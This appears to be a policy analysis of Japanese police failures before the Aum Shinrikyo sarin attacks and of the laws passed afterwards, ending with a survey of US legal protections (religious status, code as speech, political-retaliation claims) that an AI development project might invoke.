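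Rivalry has the least support. It would mean that agencies withheld information from each other or refused to help. The best example is the argument in March 1995 between the NPA and Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) over where to search first, but both wanted to search. Before that, the Nagano and Yamanashi police had collected soil together, and several forces had agreed to search simultaneously. The theory that the security police knew about Aum and hid this from detectives remains unproven. Poor communication between forces is not itself evidence of rivalry, because the officers who failed to report the July fumes may not have thought them important.

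| Explanation | Episodes that fit | Episodes that do not fit | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious protection | Slow start in the Sakamoto case; quick search of Kono's house | Namino searches of 1990; three-month wait for the soil test | Wrong about the law, partly right about police attitudes |
| Divided jurisdiction | Tokyo police drop the Sakamoto lead; news of the July 1994 fumes reaches the NPA late | Tokyo fumes of 1993; delay after November 1994 | Best explanation for the summer of 1994 |
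| Standard of evidence | No bodies in the Sakamoto case; meeting of 15 December 1994 | Inn owner's captivity; search of Kono's house | Explains the lack of arrests better than the lack of searches |
| Failure to imagine the threat | Untested fluid in Tokyo; little urgency after the sarin finding; similar mistakes abroad | Neglected kidnapping complaints; police guards for Aum's critics from October 1994 | Fits the most episodes |
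| Rivalry between agencies | NPA and MPD disagree in March 1995 | Joint soil collection; agreement on simultaneous searches | Little evidence before March 1995 |

The failure to imagine the threat fits best, mainly because it also explains why Australian customs officers and American intelligence analysts, who didn't have to deal with Japanese warrants or prefectural borders, missed the danger. This explanation overlaps with the religious one, since detectives found Aum hard to suspect partly because it was a religion.

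This explanation fits less well after August 1994, when the NPA did suspect Aum. But the police seem to have thought of Aum as the possible culprit in a past murder, which they could solve at their own pace, rather than as a group that might soon kill again. Waiting for better evidence therefore seemed reasonable, and their nervousness about religion, which senior officers later admitted, probably made them want even more evidence.

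### How police pressure affected Aum's weapons work

Whether an earlier search would have helped depends partly on how Aum reacted to the police. Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues (2012) studied this in the second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began visiting imprisoned members in 2008, and his team interviewed them repeatedly over the next four years. Tomomasa Nakagawa and Masami Tsuchiya, who had both made sarin, answered questions in person and by letter.

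The two men were on death row, recalling events from at least fifteen years earlier. Prison visits lasted at most an hour, and the team could not record them. The team is also less reliable on the police than on Aum. For example, they write that an Aum badge lay beside the body of Sakamoto, the group's best-known critic, although the police did not find his body until 1995.

Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure disrupted Aum's weapons work without deterring it. They found that fear of punishment repeatedly changed what Aum's leaders did, but found no sign that it ever weakened their commitment to these weapons.

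The clearest case is the autumn of 1990. By that summer, Hideo Murai had set up a facility at Namino and bought equipment to make poison gas. When the police arrested several leaders over the land purchase, Aum thought a larger raid was coming, took the facility apart and removed every trace of its weapons work. The arrested leaders spent about fifty days in custody, and court cases and the quarrel with the village took up much more of their time. The lost time hurt the programme because a small inner circle did most of the work.

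Bleek, an academic who worked on the early stages of this research, writes in his summary of it, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, that Aum did not revive its biological weapons programme until 1992. The police were not responsible for the whole pause, since Aum's attempts to spread botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, had already failed in the spring and summer of 1990, and it had spent about $7 million on the election. Nakagawa attributed the return to weapons to Asahara's moods.

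The complaints about fumes in Tokyo in 1993 only led Aum to move its work with bacteria to a more remote site near Mount Fuji. The work continued there that July, and members were soon trucking the product back to Tokyo. Tsuchiya made his first small amount of sarin that summer.

The police visit to Kamikuishiki in July 1994 may also have led Aum to get rid of the truck it had used in Matsumoto. The staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations thought that losing the truck might have had a major influence on Aum's choice of target and method in Tokyo. Aum did take the truck apart, and police later recovered pieces of it, but the visit may not have been the reason, because the truck was evidence of seven murders.

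Losing the truck would not have limited Aum for long on its own. Nakagawa recalled that members had converted an earlier truck in five to seven days, so they could have built another well before March 1995. The loss mattered mainly because Aum later prepared its attack in two days, which was too little time to replace the truck. If the July visit reduced the Tokyo death toll, it did so only in combination with that rush.

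The evidence that Aum destroyed its stocks after the Yomiuri Shimbun's report of 1 January 1995 is stronger. Most of the detail comes from Nakagawa, who was in charge of the chemicals, but other evidence supports his account. Tsuchiya said that when his superiors told him to make sarin again in March, he was surprised to learn that one of the ingredients had survived. Danzig and colleagues also report that the liquid used on the subway contained about 35 per cent sarin, compared with about 70 per cent at Matsumoto, which fits a hurried new batch better than an old stock.

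Members made six or seven litres of this liquid, less than a third of the volume in the January stock, and Danzig and colleagues think the attack would have been deadlier if Aum had kept the purer sarin. The newspaper report was not the only reason the chemical plant closed, since Danzig and colleagues also write that Aum stopped running it in December 1994 because of dangerous accidents. The plant had never produced finished sarin, which Aum made in laboratories.

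### Did the expected search cause the attack?

There is good evidence that Aum attacked because it expected a search. The Senate staff learned that the Japanese police had evidence that the leaders Asahara, Murai, Kiyohide Hayakawa and Tomomitsu Niimi wanted to disrupt the investigation and gain time to flee or destroy evidence. The World Religions and Spirituality Project gives much the same motive.

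But Aum had already tried to attack Kasumigaseki station. According to Danzig and colleagues, members left luggage with sprayers there on 15 March in a failed attempt to release botulinum toxin. That was three days before Asahara ordered the sarin attack and two days before senior officers settled on 22 March for the search, so a leaked date cannot have been the reason for the first attempt.

General fear of the police might have prompted the attack. By 15 March detectives were investigating Kariya's abduction, and the press had been linking Aum with crimes since January. However, Aum had also tried to spread bacteria in Tokyo in 1990 and 1993, when a police search was not likely. The Los Angeles Times reported that Aum had planned to release sarin from its Russian helicopter in late 1995. Danzig and colleagues believe that the leaders wanted the subway attack to confirm Asahara's prophecies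 and help Aum seize power, as well as to stop the police.

The expected search probably determined when and how Aum attacked in March, but not whether it would attempt mass murder. It also forced Aum to act before members had time to make better sarin or choose their own day. They attacked on Monday 20 March, the day before a public holiday. Schreiber points out that many office workers had taken that Monday off, so the trains were less crowded than usual.

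Aum's leaders feared the police on at least five occasions, in 1990, 1993, July 1994, January 1995 and March 1995. The first four times they hid, moved or destroyed evidence, and the fifth time they attacked. By then they had just killed a kidnapped man whom the Tokyo police were looking for, and they had already destroyed most of the evidence they could. Five cases are too few to predict how they would have reacted to another search, but the record suggests that Aum usually tried to hide or destroy evidence first.

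### A search in 1990

From February 1990, Kazuaki Okazaki's map of the grave of Sakamoto's son, together with the badge and the argument at Sakamoto's office, gave the Kanagawa police reasonable grounds to ask for a search warrant. Their grounds were weaker after September, when Okazaki withdrew his story.

Such a search would probably not have found much. The killers had already disposed of the bodies, the bedding and their tools. Aum's attempts to make biological weapons began in the spring, so a search in February would have been too early to find them. In the following months officers might have found large tanks of foul-smelling liquid, but they would have needed to know what to test it for. A test might well have shown nothing dangerous, since Nakagawa found that the liquid had no clear effect on mice. After the October arrests there was nothing to find.

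Nakagawa was probably the best source of evidence inside Aum. He told Danzig and colleagues that he was nervous and depressed after the murders. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where recordings of sermons played day and night. He came out calm and with more faith in Asahara. Another of the killers, Satoru Hashimoto, was also badly upset. Either man might have confessed if detectives had questioned him in November 1989. But when police came to ask questions sixteen days after the murders, Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany. By the time the map arrived, Nakagawa had probably calmed down.

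Detectives should have returned to the place on the map once the snow had melted. Finding the boy's body would have proved that this was a murder and that Okazaki knew who had committed it. He might still have refused to talk, since the police had no deal to offer him, but he could hardly have kept claiming that he had made the story up.

A full confession would have removed most of the people who later ran the chemical weapons programme. The six killers included Murai, who directed the programme, Nakagawa, who helped make the sarin, and Hayakawa, who bought arms and equipment abroad. Tsuchiya, the chemist who made the programme possible, did not become a renunciant until September 1991. Seiichi Endo, who had not taken part in the murders, might have kept working on biological weapons, but none of his worked.

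Solving the Sakamoto case in 1990 would very probably have prevented both sarin attacks, and at less risk to the public than a search at any later date. Aum could have killed witnesses, as Okazaki feared, but it could hardly have launched a mass attack to stop the investigation, since its attempts to spread botulinum toxin between March and July that year made no one ill. A search of Aum's premises alone would probably have done no more than the one at Namino, which delayed the weapons work for a year or two.

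### A search in December 1994

By December 1994 the police had two confinement cases and, at least in principle, the Matsumoto murders as grounds for a search. Aum members had also committed burglaries to obtain weapons technology. The Senate staff's chronology includes arrests for a break-in at an electronics company in November and a break-in at a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries factory in December. It does not record when the police realised that Aum was behind the break-ins, so the police may not have been able to use these cases to justify a search.

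A search before the end of 1994 would probably have found the chemical plant and the nerve agents that Aum destroyed after New Year. Making sarin was not a crime, but Aum was also producing illegal drugs and, according to the Senate staff, had begun making assault rifles in July. The police could have held people for possessing either while they worked out what the chemicals were for. The sarin might also have helped to solve the Matsumoto case. Later analysis showed that the sarin used there had the chemical features of a particular batch, which investigators might have been able to match with what remained.

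Advance warning of a police search would have been more dangerous in December 1994 than in March 1995, because Aum had more sarin in December and it was of better quality. Its leaders were also willing to kill, as shown by the VX attacks that Japan's Ministry of Justice records for that month. If they had learned of the search a few days early, they could have released sarin in Tokyo and killed far more people than the March attack did.

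But when the Yomiuri Shimbun warned Aum about two weeks later, the group spent two months destroying the stock. That is the best available guide to how it would have reacted in December, although a newspaper report about soil was less threatening than thousands of approaching officers. A December search would also have been more dangerous for the police, because they would have been entering buildings that contained finished nerve agents.

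A December search would very probably have prevented the subway attack if the police had kept the plan secret and entered the main sites on the same day. Without the stock and the ingredient from which they later made the sarin, members would have had nothing to use on 20 March. The NPA's actual plan was less promising, because the first searches were not due until late January, when Aum was already disposing of the evidence.

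### A search in early March 1995

The confinement cases were already grounds for the search that the NPA approved on 24 February, and Kariya's abduction four days later provided stronger ones. The search would have been too late to save him, as he died soon after his capture.

Officers would have found much less sarin than in December, and perhaps none, but they would still have found a great deal of evidence. When the police searched on 22 March, after two months of disposal work, they found about 200 drums of toxic chemicals, $7.9 million in cash and 22 pounds of gold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police Seize Toxic Chemicals in Raid on Japanese Sect* (1995). The newspaper later reported that the searches had turned up enough ingredients for 6.5 tons of sarin.

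A search at the beginning of March would have made the subway attack very difficult. Members made the sarin in Endo's laboratory after Asahara's order on 18 March, and the chemists could hardly have worked there with hundreds of officers going through the compound. Aum was also at its weakest, since it had destroyed its finished sarin and most of its VX.

A warning to Aum could still have ruined the plan. The group needed only about two days to carry out the attack once it was ordered, and it released the sarin three days after the police chose a date for the search. An operation involving 3,000 officers from several prefectures was difficult to keep secret for even that long. The agency's decision of 24 February had left at least several days for somebody to leak it. To reduce this risk, senior officers needed to limit knowledge of the date to a very small group until just before the search,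 and train the officers to use protective equipment under some other pretext.

A successful search might not have ended the threat, either. On 22 March the police arrested four people for illegal confinement and held a fifth after a chase, but Asahara remained free until 16 May. Before his arrest, members left a cyanide device in a lavatory at Shinjuku, one of Tokyo's busiest stations. Chemical experts told the Senate staff that it could have killed between 10,000 and 20,000 people if it had worked. Followers attempted this while police were searching for them all over Japan, so they might have tried something similar after an earlier search.

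The police could also have had more trouble keeping suspects in custody. In the spring of 1995 they arrested many members for offenses such as riding stolen bicycles and failing to return a library book. The public accepted this because twelve people had just died on the subway. Without an attack, officers would have needed stronger charges, and some leaders might have stayed free longer.

### The risk of hindsight

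These comparisons rely on information that the police did not have. Danzig and colleagues warn that even people who knew part of Aum's work at the time could easily have misjudged the group. Someone who knew only about its plans to mine uranium might have thought it strange but basically harmless, while someone who knew only about its chemical programme would have thought it formidable. Their judgement would also have depended on the date, since Aum more or less abandoned its biological work in 1991.

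Even the researchers, who had access to the people who made the weapons, had trouble establishing what had happened. In the first edition of *Aum Shinrikyo*, in 2011, they thought the chemical plant had produced a small amount of sarin, but a year later they concluded that it had not. Police working from outside, without confessions, would have made more mistakes.

A search at the wrong time could also have done harm. If officers had searched Kamikuishiki in 1991, they would probably have found no weapons, and Aum would have had another example of persecution to show its followers and the courts. Danzig and colleagues believe that the conflict at Namino strengthened Aum's sense of being under attack. A search that found nothing would also have reminded people of the Ark of Jesus case.

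But the police did not have to foresee a nerve agent attack to act. Bleek argues that Aum's leaders grew bolder because their early crimes had no consequences, and that a firm response to smaller offences may prevent larger ones. Danzig and colleagues are more doubtful about deterrence, since pressure never changed Aum's aims, but they agree that it interfered with the group's weapons work.

The inn owner's case shows what ordinary policing might have achieved. While Aum held him at Kamikuishiki in the spring of 1994, members at the same site were making the sarin they would use in Matsumoto. A warrant to look for him then would have given officers a lawful reason to go from building to building before anyone had died from sarin. They might not have understood what they saw, and Aum already had some sarin it could have used against them. But police could have decided to look for him without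 knowing what Aum intended, as long as they believed his relatives.

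## What did Japan change afterwards, and did it work?

Until the subway attack, the police wanted strong evidence of a serious crime before moving against Aum Shinrikyo. Afterwards they acted on almost any offence they could prove. Japan passed new laws over the next four years, and one of them still applies to Aum's successors.

### Mass arrests in 1995

Detectives first had to find out who Aum's members were and where they had gone. Patrols and hidden highway cameras led them to a car near Kyoto carrying encrypted files on the membership. According to the Los Angeles Times, police used the files to round up scores of suspects for offences such as trespassing, running red lights and libelling a fertilizer company. By early May police had more than 300 members in custody.

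Using minor charges against Aum required no new law, since Japanese police had long used them to investigate serious crimes. On 16 May officers found Asahara in a hidden space between two floors of an Aum building. Members also confessed to the Matsumoto attack and the Sakamoto murders. Police were also arresting leaders for serious crimes, so it is unclear how much the minor charges contributed to these results. The arrests did not prevent the attempted cyanide attack at Shinjuku station.

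The arrests did not end the group either. Hughes notes that Aum reorganised its "ministries" and kept operating after losing its top leaders.

### The sarin law and the police

In April 1995 the Diet made it a crime to make or possess sarin. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that someone holding sarin intended to kill, which closed the gap that the National Police Agency (NPA) had faced the previous November.

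If the law had existed in late 1994, police could have obtained a warrant much more easily, but senior officers who did not expect an attack might still have waited for more information before raiding the compound.

In 1996 the Diet amended the Police Act to let prefectural forces act outside their own territory against organised crime that spans several prefectures. The amendment also let the head of the National Police Agency instruct them on how to divide the work. Under these rules, the Metropolitan Police Department would probably not have needed a crime in Tokyo before joining the investigation of Aum.

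The new power to coordinate police forces would have helped less in the summer of 1994, when the Yamanashi police did not report the dead plants near Kamikuishiki to the NPA. It is useful only after someone notices that different forces' cases are connected.

Hughes reports that the police also planned to buy their own gear for chemical attacks so that they would not have to depend on the military again. The Defense Agency's 1995 defence plan listed terrorism alongside natural disasters as a reason to send troops. Hughes interprets this as a bid for a new role after the Cold War. That may be right, but the army's chemical specialists had also been indispensable that spring.

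No group like Aum has tested these reforms since, so there is little evidence of how well they would work under pressure.

### Dissolution and the revised Religious Corporations Act

In October 1995 the Tokyo District Court ordered Aum's dissolution as a religious corporation. Aum lost that status in December, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in January 1996. The Religious Corporations Act already contained the grounds for dissolution, but the authorities had lacked proof until the police arrested Aum's leaders.

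According to the Los Angeles Times, the authorities spent several years liquidating Aum's assets. The newspaper also reported in 2001 that Aum's lawyers had preserved its religious status, which is wrong if the newspaper meant legal status. A 2026 decision published by Japan's Ministry of Justice describes Aleph, the largest successor group, as an association without legal personality.

The Diet revised the Religious Corporations Act in December 1995, after the court had ordered Aum's dissolution. Religious corporations now had to report to officials, who could question them for the first time. The new rules applied to every other religious corporation in Japan, but they did not cover Aum once it had lost that status.

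If these powers had existed in 1990, the Tokyo government could have asked Aum about its finances and how it treated its members. Aum would probably have evaded the questions, and officials would still have needed its consent to enter its buildings. But a record of evasive answers might have helped the governor or a prosecutor make a case in court.

Officials did not use the power to question a corporation until 2022, according to Jiji Press' *オウム解散命令の記録廃棄 「永久保存」対象外、06年に* (2022), a report on lost court records. The Tokyo District Court had not marked its file on Aum's dissolution, the first case of its kind, for permanent preservation and destroyed it in March 2006, so the file was gone when officials began to prepare another case.

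### The Unification Church case

That case concerned the Unification Church, a religious movement founded in South Korea that had long pressed its Japanese followers for large donations. In July 2022 a man with a grudge against the church shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, who he believed had ties to it. By November the Agency for Cultural Affairs was using its power to demand reports and ask questions.

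The education ministry asked for an order dissolving the Unification Church in October 2023. The Tokyo District Court granted it in March 2025, and the High Court dismissed the church's appeal a year later. On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a final appeal. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* notes that this was the first final dissolution order based on wrongs under the Civil Code, which are grounds for compensation rather than punishment.

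The justices found that the church had systematically solicited donations over a long period, causing many people extremely serious financial and psychological harm. They thought this might continue and saw no other effective remedy. The church had argued that dissolution violated its constitutional right to religious freedom. The court replied that the order affected religious activity only indirectly, according to Jiji Press' *La Cour suprême confirme la dissolution de la secte Moon au Japon*. Kyodo News' *Japan Supreme Court upholds disbandment decision for controversial Unification Church* quotes the court as calling the order "necessary and inevitable".

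The case shows that officials can now seek dissolution without waiting for criminal convictions, whereas in Aum's case the court had evidence of mass murder. The lower threshold makes the law more useful against an organisation that harms people through donations or fraud, but it also gives religious groups more reason to worry about how officials will use it.

The process was also slow, taking more than three and a half years from the first use of the power to question to the final ruling. The courts had reason to take their time over a religious group's legal status, but such a long procedure would be of little use against a group about to attack.

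Officials did not use the power for almost 27 years, although by the Supreme Court's account the church had been harming people for much of that time. They used it only after an assassination. The revision let them look into complaints about a religious corporation but did not make them do so.

### Why the attempt to ban Aum failed

Dissolution under the Religious Corporations Act left Aum's members free to carry on as a private group. In May 1995 the Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA) sought to dissolve the group itself by beginning proceedings under the Subversive Activities Prevention Act of 1952. The authorities had invoked this law only eight times, and never in full.

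According to Hughes, about 70 per cent of the public supported using the law against Aum. The police apparently did not, because they feared that a ban would drive Aum underground and make it harder to watch. Lawyers and scholars also feared a precedent that the PSIA could use against civic groups. For the legal difficulties, Hughes cites a 1996 booklet on the law and Aum co-written by the lawyer Taro Takimoto.

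The decision belonged to the Public Security Examination Commission, a board attached to the Justice Ministry. The PSIA essentially had to prove three things:

- **Aum had acted as a group.** This was fairly easy to show, and the commission accepted it.
- **It had acted for political reasons.** The PSIA argued that Asahara wanted to replace democracy with a theocratic dictatorship. Hughes thinks the political motive was hard to establish, since the sarin attacks arose from a land dispute and a police investigation. The commission accepted this point too.
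- **It was likely to do the same again.** The commission rejected this in early 1997, because it found insufficient evidence that Aum could carry out further attacks.

By then the police had arrested Aum's leaders and searched its buildings, and they were keeping the remaining members under heavy pressure. The more they broke up the group, the harder it became for the PSIA to argue that it was about to kill again.

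The commission probably read the law correctly. The Act requires a prediction that the group will commit violence, and a group whose weapons makers are in prison is much less capable of it. Aum's surviving members have not carried out a comparable attack since, but this does not prove that the commission was right to think them incapable of one, because the police kept watching them.

The decision was also awkward for the PSIA. The Social Democratic Party's policy chief called for its abolition, while some members of the governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted a new law that would be easier to apply. In August 1997 the PSIA published a report claiming that Aum was recovering in money and members. Hughes treats the report as an attempt to justify the agency's existence. The agency had a strong interest in making that claim, though it could still have been true.

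### The surveillance law of 1999

In 1999 the Diet passed a law on groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. The law was a compromise between banning Aum and leaving it alone. It lets the group exist but requires it to accept inspections. The details below come mainly from 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加* (2026), a news report on the latest request to extend surveillance of the group.

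The law applies only to a group whose officers or members committed mass murder as part of its activities. After hearing the views of the head of the NPA, the PSIA can ask the commission to place such a group under observation for up to three years. It has to show that the group's activities need continued monitoring and that at least one of several conditions holds, such as that the person behind the killings still influences the group, that someone who was an officer at the time still is one, or that the group still has a doctrine that encourages murder.

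These conditions are much easier to prove than the one that blocked the ban, because the PSIA does not have to show that an attack is likely if it can show that the same leader still has influence.

A group under observation must report its officers, members and assets within 30 days and then every three months. PSIA officers can enter its premises, and anyone who refuses or obstructs them faces criminal penalties. A refusal like Aum's at Kamikuishiki in July 1994 would now be an offence if the group were already under observation. But observation can begin only after a group has killed, so the law would not have given officials access to Aum's buildings in 1993.

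The commission first placed Aum under observation in January 2000 and has renewed the order eight times. The PSIA asked for a ninth renewal on 2 November 2026, before the current period ends on 31 January 2027. It also wants the group to explain how it collects money and other gifts.

The PSIA carried out 106 inspections in 15 prefectures from the renewal in January 2024 to the end of October 2026, or about three a month. On 27 October 2026, nine officers inspected an Aleph building in Yokohama for more than seven hours and found photographs of Asahara and many teaching materials containing his sermons.

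During inspections, followers ignore questions or reply that they have no duty to answer, according to the agency's review for 2026, published by Japan's Ministry of Justice. At Aleph's buildings, they also delay opening the door and film the officers.

If a group withholds information, the commission can restrict its activities for up to six months at a time. Aleph has been under such restrictions continuously since March 2023. The eighth order, which began on 21 September 2026, bars Aleph from using all or part of 15 sites and from accepting gifts. Members who break such an order risk up to two years in prison or a fine of one million yen.

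The threat of restrictions has worked at least once, in 2021, when the PSIA withdrew its first request for them after Aleph submitted a report. The orders have been less effective. By July 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Aleph was still leaving some of its members, most of its assets and its businesses out of its reports. Its reports of February and May 2026 were also incomplete, which the commission gave as the reason for its latest order. Aleph has responded to the closure of its buildings by moving activities elsewhere.

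The restrictions probably deprive Aleph of money and space, but for more than three years they have failed to make it disclose information.

### Aum's successors in 2025 and 2026

Aum renamed itself Aleph and officially cut ties with Asahara in 2000, according to the Taipei Times (2018), but the PSIA did not believe it had cut them. Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in July 2018, but the agency maintains that he still has "absolute influence" over three successor groups.

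Two of Aum's successor groups, Aleph and a smaller group around a woman named Yamada, openly demand devotion to Asahara and display his portrait. The third, Hikari no Wa ("Circle of Light"), is led by Fumihiro Joyu, Aum's spokesman in 1995. The Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA) accuses it of hiding its devotion to escape surveillance, for example by displaying Buddhist pictures that the group identifies with Asahara.

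The evidence against the first two groups is fairly direct, since inspectors have found the portraits and the sermons. The argument about Hikari no Wa is harder to test, because if having portraits means a group is devoted to Asahara and not having them means it is concealing its devotion, it is unclear how a group could show that it had changed. A simpler ground for the PSIA is that Joyu was an officer of Aum at the time of the attacks.

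Aleph's leadership is also in dispute. In July 2025 the PSIA named Asahara's second son, then 31, as Aleph's de facto head (The Japan Times, *Son of executed Aum Shinrikyo founder identified as Aleph leader*, 2025). The commission agreed in September 2026 that he and his mother were officers and members. It found that he passed his wishes on staffing and accounts to senior followers without revealing his position, and that she managed money the group had sent.

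The son denies it. He told the Tokyo District Court that he had never been a member of Aleph and did not believe in Aum, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026). He is suing the state over the PSIA's attempt to inspect his flat in Koshigaya, near Tokyo. The family had refused to let the officers in, and the PSIA filed a criminal complaint with the Saitama police, who then searched the flat and found tens of millions of yen in cash.

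These details come from The Tokyo Reporter's *Police seize tens of millions of yen in raid* (2026). The article is dated June 2026 but cites a television report of 16 July, so the search probably took place in 2025. The cash is consistent with the claim that the family handles Aleph's money but does not prove it. The lawsuit may help settle how far the PSIA can go when it regards someone's home as part of a group's premises.

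In another case, in February 2026, the Tokyo High Court found that the danger from Aum's successors "has not been eliminated". The state had refused to give Asahara's remains to his second daughter, arguing that their resting place could become a shrine. The judges agreed that the group could use the remains to attract followers, but ordered the state to hand them over because the daughter had promised to keep them away from the group (News On Japan, *Remains of Executed Aum Leader to Be Returned to Daughter*).

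This evidence shows that some of the successors still revere a man who ordered mass murder and that the largest hides much of its money, but not that they are planning violence. Monitoring seems justified on that basis. We can't tell how much it has contributed to the absence of further attacks, because the leaders and chemists who made the sarin were already in prison when it began.

### Did fear of Aum weaken civil liberties?

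In 1999 the Diet also passed a law that let the police tap telephones in criminal investigations. The filmmaker Tatsuya Mori argues in *Poison Gas, Terror, and the Historical Imagination* (2005) that fear of Aum made people willing to accept greater state power. He thinks such laws would have provoked angry protests before the subway attack. His other examples are the surveillance law, new rules on defence cooperation with the United States, and a law on the national flag and anthem.

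Mori made two documentaries about Aum, filming partly from inside its buildings. He describes looking out at a society that hated Aum and no longer tried to understand why its members had killed. He fears that the habit of managing crises became permanent and that people came to accept it as natural.

Mori's case is strongest on the surveillance law, which the Diet wrote with Aum in mind after the attempt to ban the group had failed. It is weaker on the others. The flag and the American alliance had long been political issues in Japan, and he offers no evidence that legislators or voters changed their minds about them because of Aum.

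The history of the ban is also evidence against his argument. Most of the public wanted it, and the PSIA was eager to use its powers, but the commission still refused to impose it. The surveillance law that followed is narrower than the 1952 Act in that it applies only to groups that have already committed mass murder. The PSIA must also return to the commission at least every three years and give the group a chance to respond.

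Victims of Aum's crimes, local governments and people living near the successor groups asked the justice minister or the head of the PSIA for stricter measures twelve times between January 2024 and October 2026. Shizue Takahashi, whose husband died in the subway attack while working at Kasumigaseki station, said on the attack's anniversary in 2026 that she was still angry that Aum's successors existed under new names (Jiji Press, *31 год после атаки с зарином в токийском метро*, 2026).

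The wiretapping law is harder to judge. It set out when tapping was allowed, which could be an improvement after the Kanagawa police's illegal tapping in the 1980s. But the NPA refused to admit that case, so critics had good reason to doubt that the police would follow the new rules.

Mori was right to worry that an emergency measure could become permanent. The commission has granted every renewal it has decided so far, mostly on evidence from an agency that needs Aum to justify part of its work. One ground for surveillance is the influence of Asahara, who died in 2018, and it is hard to see when that ground would expire. If the commission approves the ninth request, surveillance that began in 2000 under a three-year order will last until 2030.

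## What legal protections could shield an AI project today?

Japan's surveillance law lets officials inspect a group only after its members have committed mass murder, so it would not apply to an AI project that has harmed nobody. This section focuses on projects that could claim protection as a religion, a political cause or scientific research, and on projects that AI laws miss because they are small or keep their work private. Large companies can use some of the same protections, but regulators know where to find them.

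Developers train an AI model by running a training algorithm on large amounts of data. This produces a file of numbers called weights, which anyone with suitable computers can copy and run. Legislators often use compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as a rough measure of how powerful a model might be.

### An AI church

The best-known religious claim came from Way of the Future, which the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2015 while working on Google's self-driving cars. According to 24sata's *Želite li biti kućni ljubimac ili stoka?*, a Croatian news article, it aimed to develop and promote an AI-based deity. Levandowski expected a peaceful "Transition" in which a superior intelligence would take control of the planet from people. Epstein writes in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that he filed paperwork with the Internal Revenue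 Service (IRS), the US tax authority, to register the group as a church.

The IRS granted the church tax exemption. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* says the church reported no activities, assets, revenue or expenses between 2015 and 2017. It dissolved at the end of 2020, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). The Croatian article dates the closure to 2021 and adds that the church gave away its remaining funds, a little over $175,000. Levandowski later revived it, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) mentions a report that it had already drawn a couple of thousand people. Little news of it has appeared since, so it is unclear whether it is still active.

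Way of the Future, a group devoted to AI, is a useful example because it obtained a church's tax status despite having accomplished very little. Nothing links it to violence or to any dangerous model.

### Religious freedom in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the free exercise of religion. But in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) the Supreme Court held that this does not generally excuse believers from neutral laws that apply to everyone. Congress responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which allows the federal government to substantially burden someone's religious practice only if it has a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means of pursuing it.

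This protection can be strong. In 2006 the Supreme Court relied on the Act to protect a small church whose members drank a hallucinogenic tea, because the government had not shown a compelling reason to stop that particular group. The Act does not bind the states. Some states, including Illinois, have their own versions, but California and New York do not.

An AI church would first have to show that its belief was sincere and that a federal rule burdened its practice. An order to stop training might well count as a burden if members regarded training as a religious duty. The government could easily argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but it would need evidence about that church's model, and a judge might ask why an audit would not be enough. The Act would therefore help a church more against a ban than against an inspection.

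Religious status would protect an AI project least against a criminal search. A judge who has seen evidence of a crime can issue a warrant to search a church as well as a warehouse, just as Japanese judges could for Aum's buildings.

Tax officials face tighter limits when they investigate churches. Under section 7611 of the Internal Revenue Code, the IRS may begin an inquiry into a church only if a senior Treasury official reasonably believes, from facts recorded in writing, that the church may owe tax or may not qualify for exemption. The IRS must then notify the church and offer it a conference before examining its records. The IRS normally has two years to finish the inquiry.

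Churches also do not have to apply for tax exemption or file the annual returns that most charities file. An AI church could therefore be less visible to outsiders than an ordinary non-profit laboratory. But section 7611's protections do not cover criminal investigations or inquiries into anyone other than the church, so the IRS could still look into the leader's own taxes.

### Computer code as speech

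The First Amendment also protects speech, which may include some computer code. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court sided with him, but it did not extend its reasoning to code that only machines read, and its ruling is not binding today.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They work for organisations concerned with AI risk and want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models, but their argument is mostly persuasive. However, someone who publishes weights so that other researchers can study them could reasonably claim to be communicating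 with people.

Courts have not settled whether code is protected speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), which concerned New Jersey's restrictions on files for 3D-printed guns, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit refused to treat all code as protected speech. It set out a five-factor test instead, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains, and dismissed Defense Distributed's case. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) still sees the ruling as an opening for technology companies, because the judges accepted that sufficiently expressive code can be protected. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness to qualify for protection.

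If model weights are speech, the government would have the most trouble defending rules that stop people from publishing them. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme with proper procedures could survive, but an order classifying AI research as secret would require proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also conclude that federal agencies would need a new act of Congress to license models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech safeguards into any licensing system because nobody knows how the courts will rule.

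None of these protections gives a developer the right to keep investigators out. A free-speech claim could delay a ban on publishing a model, but police with evidence of a crime can seize even documents that are clearly speech.

### Political views and compelled disclosure

Officials also may not punish a project for its political opinions. In 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, permanently barred the Trump administration from enforcing measures that cut the AI company Anthropic off from government work. She found that the measures were retaliation for the company's criticism of the government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She relied partly on what officials had said and done at the time. Officials who publicly denounced a group's beliefs before investigating it would give its lawyers similar evidence.

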